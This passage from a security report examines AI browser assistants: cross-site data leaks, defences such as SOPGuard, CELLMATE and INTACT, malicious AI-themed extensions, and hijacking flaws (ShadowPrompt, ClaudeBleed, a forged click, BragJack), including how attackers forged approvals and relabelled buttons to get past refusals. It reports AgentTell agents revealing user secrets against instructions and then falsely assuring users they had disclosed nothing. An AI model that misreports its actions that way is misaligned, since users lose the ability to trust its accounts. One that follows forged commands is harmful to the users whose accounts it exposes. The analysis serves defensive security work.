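The most reliable way to prevent leaks between sites would be to forbid the assistant from combining sites. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes a rule close to this, in which the software keeps a list of every origin whose content has entered the chat. While the list is empty, the assistant can contact any site. Once the list contains one origin, the assistant can contact only that origin, and once it contains more than one, the assistant can't make any requests.

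This rule doesn't need a model to work out where a piece of text came from, so an injection can't corrupt that judgement. But it would end the conference task as soon as the assistant had read the email, because the assistant couldn't then open the form. It would also rule out much of what vendors promote. Two of Berschadski's examples of useful work exist to move data between sites: an agent that scans professional profiles and creates candidate files in a recruiter's own system, and one that collects invoices from several billing sites and reconciles them.

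SOPGuard allows such tasks but may interrupt them constantly. If a recruiter's assistant copied five details from each of 20 profiles and typed each one separately, it would trigger 100 approval requests. After 50 requests, Anthropic's coding testers rarely refused even a dangerous command. A vendor could instead ask once for each pair of sites, but in the conference example, approving the transfer of a flight number from the mail site to the form would then also cover the booking reference.

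It would be better for the user to approve a specific piece of data for a specific field. The user's request often identifies that data, as in "enter my flight number", and a pop-up could show if the assistant was about to send 300 words of email instead. None of the three designs does this, and it would work poorly for open-ended requests such as "fill in the rest from my inbox".

### Harm within a single site

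Rules that restrict moving data between origins don't apply to an attack that stays within one origin. Trail of Bits showed that when a user asked for a summary, a malicious message on a social network could make the assistant collect the user's contacts or parts of other conversations. The assistant could then send this data to the attacker through the same network's chat. Under SOPGuard, the data's label would match its destination, and Trail of Bits' own rule would let the assistant keep using that site.

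CELLMATE would do better here because it distinguishes between actions. If the user asked only for a summary, its rules could let the assistant read messages but not send them. Chrome's read-only set would have the same effect. But if the user asked the assistant to reply to a message, all of these designs would have to let the assistant write on the site, and it could put the stolen text in the reply.

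### Secrets an assistant reveals by clicking

An assistant can also reveal what it has read without typing any of it. *AGENTTELL* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check which role a trade union has recorded for them, and who has told it not to tell any website about their accounts or personal details. Later, the user asks the agent to register them for a community event. The event's site lets people register through one of several organisations, including the union, or choose "Continue without an organization". If the agent chooses the union, the site learns that the user is a member. Agents that had read the membership record chose the union in 90.3% of sessions.

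The AgentTell benchmark has 20 scenarios that test whether an agent's choices reveal a secret about the user, such as their occupation, subscription or bank. Each scenario includes a general option that completes the task just as well as the one that reveals the secret. The sites contained no prompt injections and never asked for the secret. Agents that had learned a secret still chose the revealing option in 61.1% of sessions, even though the user had told them not to share such information. They chose the general option in 31.2% of sessions, compared with 87.2% for agents that hadn't seen a secret.

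Instructions helped less than one might expect. In 18.1% of the sessions with a secret, the agent noted to itself that it wouldn't share what it had learned, but it revealed the secret in 56.7% of those sessions. In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent assured the user that it hadn't disclosed any personal details.

Some of these leaks matter more than others. An agent that opens the help page for the user's own subscription is behaving much as a good human assistant would, and many users would be annoyed if it didn't. But a person might have good reason to hide union membership, which the agents revealed more often than most other facts. They also often revealed the user's occupation or account settings, though they rarely revealed which bank or health provider the user had. Shahriar and colleagues ran these tests on simple, artificial sites, using an agent program called Browser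 Use rather than a commercial extension.

None of the three designs would reliably prevent this. SOPGuard checks text before the agent types it, and a click on "Register through your union" contains no text from the earlier page. Chrome's gate would classify the event site as relevant. CELLMATE could in principle block the request that the union option sends, but only if someone knew in advance that choosing that option would reveal a secret.

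Keeping less information between tasks is more promising. Agents revealed secrets far more often when they had needed them for the earlier task than when they had only come across them. Shahriar and colleagues suggest keeping only what the next task needs, because clearing everything would break tasks that depend on earlier ones. If two tasks are unrelated, as the union record and the event were, the user can start a new conversation, as long as the assistant doesn't carry memories between conversations.

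### Showing the model one element at a time

INTACT, a defence built by Iqbal and published in October 2026, limits what the model can combine within a single page. It builds on the finding, mentioned earlier, that browsers attribute much of the content third parties create to the website itself. As a page loads, INTACT records which script created or changed each element. This also covers a gap in Chrome's origin sets. Chrome can hide an unrelated frame, but it treats text that an advertiser's script writes directly into the page as the site's own.

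INTACT then gives the model one element at a time, along with the user's request and a short log of the steps so far. For each element, the model decides whether the task requires it to click, type or select something. It can act only on the current element, so a hostile note reading "click the other link" can't cause that click. Ordinary code checks that the element supports the action, and INTACT prompts the user before acting on anything from a third party.

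In one of Iqbal's examples, an online shop embeds a payment company's card form in a frame, and the payment company adds a hidden field for the names of the items in the user's basket. An agent that read the whole page at once filled in the names, but INTACT did not, because the basket was not in the model's input when it processed the field.

Iqbal tested INTACT on copies of 1,091 real web pages, each with one added attack, and told the model to obey any instructions it found. The test measures how well INTACT contains a model that is already following an attacker's instructions. Attacks got through 12.8% of the time with INTACT, compared with 73.1% for an agent that planned from the whole page. The attacks that got through INTACT could only trigger a request for the user's approval. On the same pages without attacks, 112 of the 1,091 tasks would have required such a request.

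INTACT's main drawback is that it is slow. It took a median of 83 seconds to plan a task, compared with 2.5 seconds for the whole-page agent, and the median slowdown was 34 times. Iqbal estimates that running more of the model's calls in parallel would cut the median to 12.5 seconds, but hasn't built this. In an evaluation by a language model, INTACT lost the ability to do 3.7% of the tasks. That figure is tentative, because the same model was used to make the plans and evaluate them, and nobody carried the plans out.

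INTACT doesn't solve the conference problem, because it assumes the site itself is honest and doesn't cover attacks that span several pages. If a vendor applied the same method to the form, the model would see each field without the email, so it couldn't paste the confirmation. It also couldn't fill in the flight number unless the user had included it in the request. INTACT can't compare prices across a page for the same reason.

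### What an extension can do without the browser's help

CELLMATE runs as a Chrome extension, separate from whichever assistant it restricts. It works only if no other extension interferes with network requests and the assistant can't use developer tools. Claude in Chrome doesn't meet the second condition, because it clicks and types through Chrome's debugging interface. Meng and colleagues suggest that companies enforce these conditions with Chrome policies, or that browser makers build the checks into the browser.

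An extension's vendor could also build something like SOPGuard without Google's help. The extension can identify which tab each piece of text came from, and its own code does the typing, so it can attach the labels and check them. Screenshots would be harder, since one image can contain content from several origins and the extension would have to label it with all of them. Chrome couldn't easily do this for an extension, because the text goes to the vendor's server and comes back reworded, and Chrome has no record of which page it came from.

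A vendor could give its extension separate lists of sites it may read and sites it may change, as Chrome does for its own agent. But Chrome would not enforce those lists, because a host permission covers both reading and changing a page. Google would have to split that permission into one for reading and one for changing, and apply both to the debugging interface, for the limits to hold even when an attacker controls the extension.

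INTACT runs on unmodified Chromium, which outside software controls through the same kind of debugging commands that Chrome offers to extensions, so an extension with the `debugger` permission could probably do much of the same work. However, INTACT's recording code runs alongside the page's own scripts, and a hostile script could tamper with it. Iqbal notes that moving the code into the browser would prevent this.

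Companies can also buy some of this protection from the browser's maker. According to Berschadski, the paid version of Chrome for businesses inspects the data that agents move and can block transfers of sensitive material to public language models. It also lets administrators stop extensions from collecting page content without authorisation. Such rules work best for data with a recognisable form, such as card numbers. A booking reference is six letters and digits in an ordinary email, and it contains nothing the software could use to recognise that it doesn't belong in a conference form.

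## Malicious extensions and hijacked assistants

Site lists and approval prompts work only if the extension enforces them and follows only its user's instructions. Some extensions are malicious from the start, and others become malicious when an attacker takes over their updates. Even a legitimate extension may follow instructions that didn't come from its user.

### Fake AI assistants in the Chrome Web Store

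*Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions*, a study by researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found 154 previously unreported malicious extensions among 5,551 AI-themed ones. The researchers collected extensions released between January and mid-September 2025 that had AI-related words in their names or descriptions. They checked each publisher's record, searched the code for disguised sections and risky functions, and watched which servers the extensions contacted. They then reviewed the suspicious ones by hand.

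The 154 make up about 2.8% of the sample, but this is only a rough guide to how many AI assistants are malicious, because the keyword search also picked up photo editors and other products that don't read pages for a language model. Two of the campaigns involved at least 68 and 75 extensions, so a few operators may account for much of the total. When the researchers added 187 malicious extensions from public reports, only 29 of the combined 341 had a generative AI theme.

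One of these, Supersonic AI, offered to write replies and summarise messages in Gmail and Outlook. When a user clicked "Generate reply", it sent the whole email thread to an outside server. It also sent emails that the user had merely opened, including one with a LinkedIn verification code.

Most AI extensions send a thread after the user clicks, so that behavior alone is weak evidence of bad intent. Only one of the 97 scanners on VirusTotal, a service that checks files and web addresses, flagged Supersonic's server. The extension had 26 users, and the researchers suspected that its reviews were fake. Whether its makers meant to steal data or were careless, the extension sent a verification code out of the browser without the user asking for anything.

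The extension "DeepSeek AI | Free AI Assistant" copied the look of the real DeepSeek service and passed users' questions to it, while also contacting a server that 11 scanners flagged. Its first two versions were harmless, and a later update added the malicious code. "Perplexity Search" sent prompts typed in the address bar to its own server, which then forwarded the browser to the real Perplexity, so users got the answer they expected and had no reason to suspect anything.

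The study's list also includes one version of TinaMind, an extension from the 2025 audit described earlier. The study's source for this entry is an investigation of the attack on Cyberhaven, a legitimate extension that intruders had taken over, so TinaMind was probably a victim of the same kind of takeover.

In 2026, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, reported 18 high-risk AI extensions to Google, which removed some and warned the owners of others. Unit 42's examples include Supersonic AI, so the two counts overlap. Unit 42 sorted the extensions into six types: remote-control tools, credential and personal data stealers, search hijackers, brand impersonators, spyware, and extensions that read sensitive data from the page.

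The most powerful example was "Chrome MCP Server - AI Browser Control", whose store page promised that data would never leave the browser. Once the user clicked "Connect", a remote server could send it more than 30 commands, including commands to take screenshots and run code in the user's open tab. The extension requested access to every site and the `debugger`, `scripting` and `webRequest` permissions, the last of which lets an extension observe network traffic.

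Neither study counts how often malicious extensions requested each permission. A permission list would be a poor way to identify them, because legitimate extensions can use the same permissions. Claude in Chrome, for example, uses `debugger` and `scripting`. The 2025 study cites an analysis of more than 300,000 extensions in which 51% requested overly broad access, far more than are suspected of theft.

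The largest well-documented theft targeted conversations with chatbots. Microsoft investigated extensions that imitated AI assistants and collected full URLs and chats from ChatGPT and DeepSeek. The extensions were reportedly installed about 900,000 times, and Microsoft's security software detected activity in more than 20,000 organisations. TechRadar's *This new malware campaign is stealing chat logs via Chrome extensions* describes two extensions that OX Security, a security company, had found imitating a genuine product. Their combined installations were similar in number. The similar targets and numbers suggest that both accounts describe the same campaign.

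A chat can be more revealing than a browsing history, because people paste in code, draft letters and describe their plans. Unit 42 found that some extensions intercept prompts inside the page, before the browser encrypts them for sending. Such an extension could also change a prompt before the chatbot receives it.

### Would site limits have stopped them?

Chrome's site limits apply to dishonest extensions too, because the browser enforces them. Whether the limits would have helped depends on how each extension got its data.

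| Extension | What it did | Effect of Chrome's site limits |
|---|---|---|
| Supersonic AI | Sent the user's emails to a server | Could keep it off other sites, but not out of the inbox it was meant to work in |
| Fake chatbot assistants | Copied chats and page addresses | Could keep it from reading chats on excluded sites, though it might still get addresses another way |
| Chrome MCP Server | Let a remote server control the browser | A user's setting would restrict scripts but probably not the debugger; an administrator's block should restrict both |
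| Perplexity Search | Redirected prompts from the address bar | None, because it used a search setting and not access to pages |
| Reverse Recruiting | Forwarded users' keys for AI services, along with résumés and salary expectations | None on details the user had given the extension directly |
| Huiyi translator | Monitored requests on every site and could redirect traffic through a proxy server | Would restrict the monitoring, but probably not the proxy |

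A malicious developer can build an extension that needs the data they want to steal. An email assistant has to read email, and a job application assistant needs a résumé. Least privilege removes access that the advertised function doesn't require, so it offers little protection against these extensions.

Site limits are more useful when an update turns a legitimate extension malicious. If a user had set TinaMind to "on click" before the malicious update, the setting would still have applied afterward.

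Chrome-enforced restrictions limit what an attacker can make an extension do after it is installed. Underhill (2026) reports in *Fake AI Chrome Extensions Exposed 260,000 Users, Targeting Gmail* that 30 fake assistants took some of their instructions from remote servers. Their operators could therefore change what the extensions did without publishing an update, but they couldn't use those instructions to lift Chrome's restrictions.

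### The confused deputy

A legitimate extension can do similar damage if it follows instructions from the wrong party. Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a program tricked into using its authority for someone else.

An office print service may be able to open every file on the network. If it checks only its own access before printing, an employee who isn't allowed to read a colleague's salary letter can get a copy by asking the service to print it. The service has exactly the access its job requires, but it doesn't check whether the person asking is allowed to see the file.

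An AI extension can make the same mistake because it can use all the accounts the user is signed in to. Another extension without access to Gmail can still have Claude read the user's mail if it can give Claude instructions.

These instructions arrive through a channel meant for the user or the vendor, so the model has much less reason to treat them as suspect than it does with the prompt injections described earlier, which arrive as outside content.

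Chrome lets an extension accept messages from websites named in its manifest. Anthropic used this feature in Claude in Chrome to let new users start a demonstration task from a web page during onboarding.

Researchers at companies that sell security products found several flaws in how Claude's extension and similar products decided whose commands to accept. These companies have a commercial interest in making the dangers seem serious. Fixes by the affected vendors and outside checks confirm some of the findings, but the evidence for others comes mainly from the company that reported them.

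### ShadowPrompt: trusting too many addresses

Koi's *ShadowPrompt*, published in March 2026, describes a flaw in the Claude in Chrome extension that let any website send Claude instructions as if the user had typed them. The victim only had to visit a malicious page. The extension had more than three million users at the time.

Anthropic's extension accepted prompts from every subdomain of `claude.ai`, although the onboarding page was on the main site. One subdomain hosted an Arkose Labs CAPTCHA, a test for telling people from bots. An old version of the CAPTCHA had a cross-site scripting flaw that let an outside website run code on that subdomain. The extension treated that code as Anthropic's own.

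This is the wildcard problem described earlier, but in a list of trusted senders instead of permitted sites. An organisation could have kept a careful allowlist for Claude and still been vulnerable, because the error was in a list that only Anthropic controlled.

Koi demonstrated an attack that stole an access token, which gave continuing access to a victim's Gmail, Google Drive and contacts. Koi says the attack triggered no permission prompts, and that an attacker could also have exported Claude chats or sent email in the victim's name.

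Anthropic confirmed the flaw a day after Koi reported it in December 2025. On January 15, 2026, it changed the extension to accept these messages only from `https://claude.ai` itself. Koi tested the new version three days later and found that it rejected messages from other addresses. Arkose Labs fixed its component in February, which also protected people using older versions of the extension. TechRadar's *No clicks, no permission prompts. Just visit a page* reports that Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.41.

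### ClaudeBleed: trusting everything on the right page

After that fix, the extension checked which site a message came from, but not who had written the script that sent it. Extensions can run their own scripts on `claude.ai`, as they can on other sites.

LayerX, a browser security company, disclosed a flaw in Claude's browser extension in May 2026 under the name ClaudeBleed. LayerX's test extension added a script to the `claude.ai` page, and Claude's extension treated the script's messages as if they came from Anthropic. The company used this to share a restricted Google Drive file with an outsider, take code from a private GitHub project, and email a summary of the user's last five messages to another address.

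LayerX says the attacking extension needed no permissions, which is true in that its manifest requested no special ones. But it had to run a content script on `claude.ai`, and Chrome's site settings cover content scripts. If the user had confined the extension to other sites, it couldn't have sent the messages.

Claude's approval prompts didn't stop the first version of the attack. LayerX could supply the user's confirmations itself, because Claude didn't tie each "yes" closely enough to a particular action. Claude still refused some requests, such as sharing an organisation's Drive files with outsiders. LayerX got around this by changing the text on the page so that a sensitive button appeared harmless to Claude. An approval can fail this way even when the model is trying to follow its rules, because the model relies on the page to work out what a button does.

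The flaw was Anthropic's error, because Anthropic had allowed a web page to command an extension with access to the user's other accounts. Chrome worked as designed when it let another extension change that page. LayerX researcher Aviad Gispan puts too much of the blame on Chrome when he writes, as quoted by CyberScoop, that the flaw "effectively breaks Chrome's extension security".

LayerX reported the flaw on April 27. Anthropic replied the next day that it already had a report of the same problem and that the next release would remove the part of the extension that accepted these messages. According to LayerX, version 1.0.70, released on May 6, kept that part and added approval prompts in the side panel.

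These prompts were stronger than the earlier ones, because Chrome keeps the side panel separate from web pages and another extension can't simply click "Approve" there. But they offered no protection if the user had chosen "Act without asking". LayerX also found a way to start a session without approvals even when the user's setting required them. AI Central's *Open Sesame!* reports that LayerX got around the update in less than three hours.

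### The forged click

Anthropic's next change reduced the damage an attacker could do. According to The Hacker News, a security news site, Anthropic stopped web pages from sending Claude arbitrary text and let them start only nine fixed tasks. Three were practice exercises, three used DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and three read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc or calendar.

In July, the company Manifold Security disclosed that another extension could still start those tasks. A click on a particular button on `claude.ai` started a task in Claude's extension. The extension didn't check whether the click came from a person or a script, although browsers provide that information.

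As with ClaudeBleed, an attacker needed an extension that could run a script on `claude.ai`. In the default mode, the user still had to approve the task before Claude could read anything, but in "Act without asking" mode the task ran immediately. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in "Act without asking".

The higher score may overstate the harm from the forged click alone. A script could make Claude read the inbox, but it couldn't write Claude's instructions or read the result in the side panel. The danger is greater if the inbox already contains a hostile email. Reading only on request protects people partly because an attacker has to wait for them to ask, and a forged click would remove that wait.

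Manifold also found that the side panel could start without approvals if its URL contained a certain option. Anthropic closed the report, saying that only its extension sets the option, for tasks the user has told Claude to run unattended. Outsiders had no direct way to set it, but Manifold warned that a later bug could give them one.

Anthropic closed the forged-click report as well, saying it was tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, which "remains open pending a complete fix". It marked its internal report as resolved before June 9. On July 7, Manifold found the same code in version 1.0.80, and The Hacker News confirmed this by examining the extension. There was no patch as of July 14, and outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic still planned one or had accepted the remaining risk.

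### BragJack: the same error in AI browsers

In September 2026, Gal Weizman of Forever Security showed that this kind of misplaced trust affected other companies' assistants as well as Anthropic's. His attack, BragJack, worked on Claude in Chrome and on the assistants in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon.

The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) explains the design these assistants share. The part of the assistant inside the browser can read pages or act on them, and it accepts commands from a trusted web page belonging to the vendor. Weizman's extension altered that page and sent commands through it. The extension needed permission to change web pages and to change network traffic, and ad blockers commonly have both permissions.

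Some vendors also trusted pages they didn't need to trust. According to Хакер's *Вредоносное расширение может перехватить контроль над ИИ-помощниками в Chromium-браузерах* (2026), Comet's assistant accepted commands from a Perplexity test site that had weaker protection than the main one. Ankura (2026) reports that Weizman reached Claude through a marketing page that could pass prompts to the side panel.

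The attacker's capabilities depended on how much access each vendor had given its assistant. In Chrome, the extension could read files on the user's computer, take screenshots and turn on the camera and microphone, but it couldn't direct an agent. In Comet, it could read local files, take screenshots, read the browsing history and control the agent, but it couldn't use the camera or microphone. In one test, Comet's agent opened the victim's email, summarised it and sent the summary to an address Weizman had chosen. In Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome, the attacker could control the agent but couldn't read local files.

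Approvals given in conversation offer little protection here. Weizman calls the technique "prompt forcing" because the attacker can keep writing as the user. If the assistant questions a request, the attacker can send another message confirming it. Edge had a stronger barrier, with separate modes for thinking and acting, but Weizman exploited a timing error in the switch between them.

Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026 (version 143.0.7499.192), and Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw on July 2 (version 150.0.4078.48). Both are listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The flaws in Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome aren't listed, so their details depend on Forever Security's account. Ankura reports that the vendors have patched the flaws and that nobody is known to have used BragJack in a real attack.

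The vendors paid Weizman rewards ranging from $600 for Claude in Chrome to $7,000 each for Chrome and Comet. Clubic's *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données* attributes the gap to what the attacks could reach, since access to files or a camera is worth more than control of an agent. That is plausible, but companies also set their own reward scales, so the amounts measure severity only loosely.

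In November, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* showed that the same trust in a `claude.ai` session had let a browser extension run commands on a user's computer through Claude's desktop app. The attack used a feature that Anthropic said it would retire.

### What the attacker gains

All of these attacks except ShadowPrompt require the victim to install a malicious extension first. An obvious objection is that such an extension could do plenty of harm without an AI assistant. If it can read every site, it can copy the user's email directly, which is simpler than hijacking Claude to do it.

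This objection is strong when an attacker already has access to the whole web. It is weaker in the case of ClaudeBleed, where an extension that ran only on `claude.ai` could reach Gmail, Drive and GitHub. A user or administrator who checked which sites the extension could change would have greatly underestimated its power. The Chrome and Comet attacks also reached files on the computer, which access to websites doesn't normally allow.

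A hijacked assistant also saves the attacker work. A conventional malicious extension needs code to find and steal a particular document on each service, while a hijacked assistant can search for it from a plain-English description.

So far, there is much stronger evidence of actual harm from fake assistants that steal chats than from attacks that hijack real assistants. The fake assistants had hundreds of thousands of installations, while researchers demonstrated ShadowPrompt, ClaudeBleed, the forged click and BragJack on test accounts. Criminals may not need to hijack Claude as long as people will install a fake chatbot that asks for the same access.

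### Limiting who can give commands

Most of the controls in the earlier sections limit what an assistant may access but don't determine who may command it within those limits. Even if a company configures them perfectly, its assistant could still follow someone else's commands.

To control who gives it commands, an extension has to check that each command comes from the right site, the right script and a real user action. Anthropic's first fix addressed the site, but ClaudeBleed used the wrong script and Manifold's attack faked the user action. An extension can find out from Chrome which page sent a message and whether a click was genuine, but not, reliably, who wrote a script that runs as part of the page.

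LayerX recommends that Anthropic require signed messages and tie every approval to one action with a single-use code. Tying approvals this way would prevent an attacker from reusing a general "yes". Signed messages would help only if Anthropic kept other scripts on the page from accessing the signing key or requesting a signature. Otherwise a malicious extension could have its own messages signed.

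A simpler solution is to accept commands only from the extension's own side panel, which other extensions can't normally change. New users could no longer start a demonstration from a web page, but the extension could still read pages and carry out tasks. Under least privilege, a website shouldn't be able to direct the assistant unless the product requires it.

Google and Perplexity can't adopt this solution as easily, because their assistants depend on a web page that sends commands to the browser. They have to keep other extensions out of that page. Mistakes there can be serious, as Unit 42 warned in a separate article on AI browsers, because a privileged assistant may let attackers send commands to the browser's core.

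### Where site restrictions still help

An administrator can reduce the damage from a hijacked assistant by using site restrictions to keep the assistant off sensitive sites and to keep other extensions off the pages that send it commands.

| Attack | Keeping the assistant off sensitive sites | Keeping other extensions off the vendor's pages |
|---|---|---|
| ShadowPrompt | Protects the excluded sites | No effect, because the attack came from a website |
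| ClaudeBleed | Protects the excluded sites | Prevents the attack |
| Forged click | Protects Gmail, Docs and Calendar if the list excludes them | Prevents the attack |
| BragJack | Protects the excluded sites, but not local files or the camera | Should prevent the attack if the block covers every page the assistant trusts |

As with prompt injection, the first kind of restriction works only if the extension's code enforces the list. It also protects only the sites it excludes. The researchers mostly stole email and shared documents, which many people install an assistant to work with.

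The second kind disrupts employees' work less, since few other extensions need to work on Claude's website. An administrator can add `claude.ai` and its subdomains to Chrome's blocked hosts for all extensions, and make an exception for Claude's own. Chrome then prevents the others from injecting scripts there or modifying the site's traffic, the two abilities that BragJack combined. A broad wildcard helps here because it also covers forgotten test and marketing pages on the same domain.

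People who manage their own browsers have a harder time, because Chrome has no ordinary setting that allows an extension on every site except one. An ad blocker is of little use if it has to wait for a click on each page, so most people will leave it with access to every site, including `claude.ai`. Chrome keeps each profile's extensions separate, so they can instead create a new profile and install only the AI extension there. Other extensions then can't send it commands, though a website still could if the vendor repeated the mistake behind ShadowPrompt.
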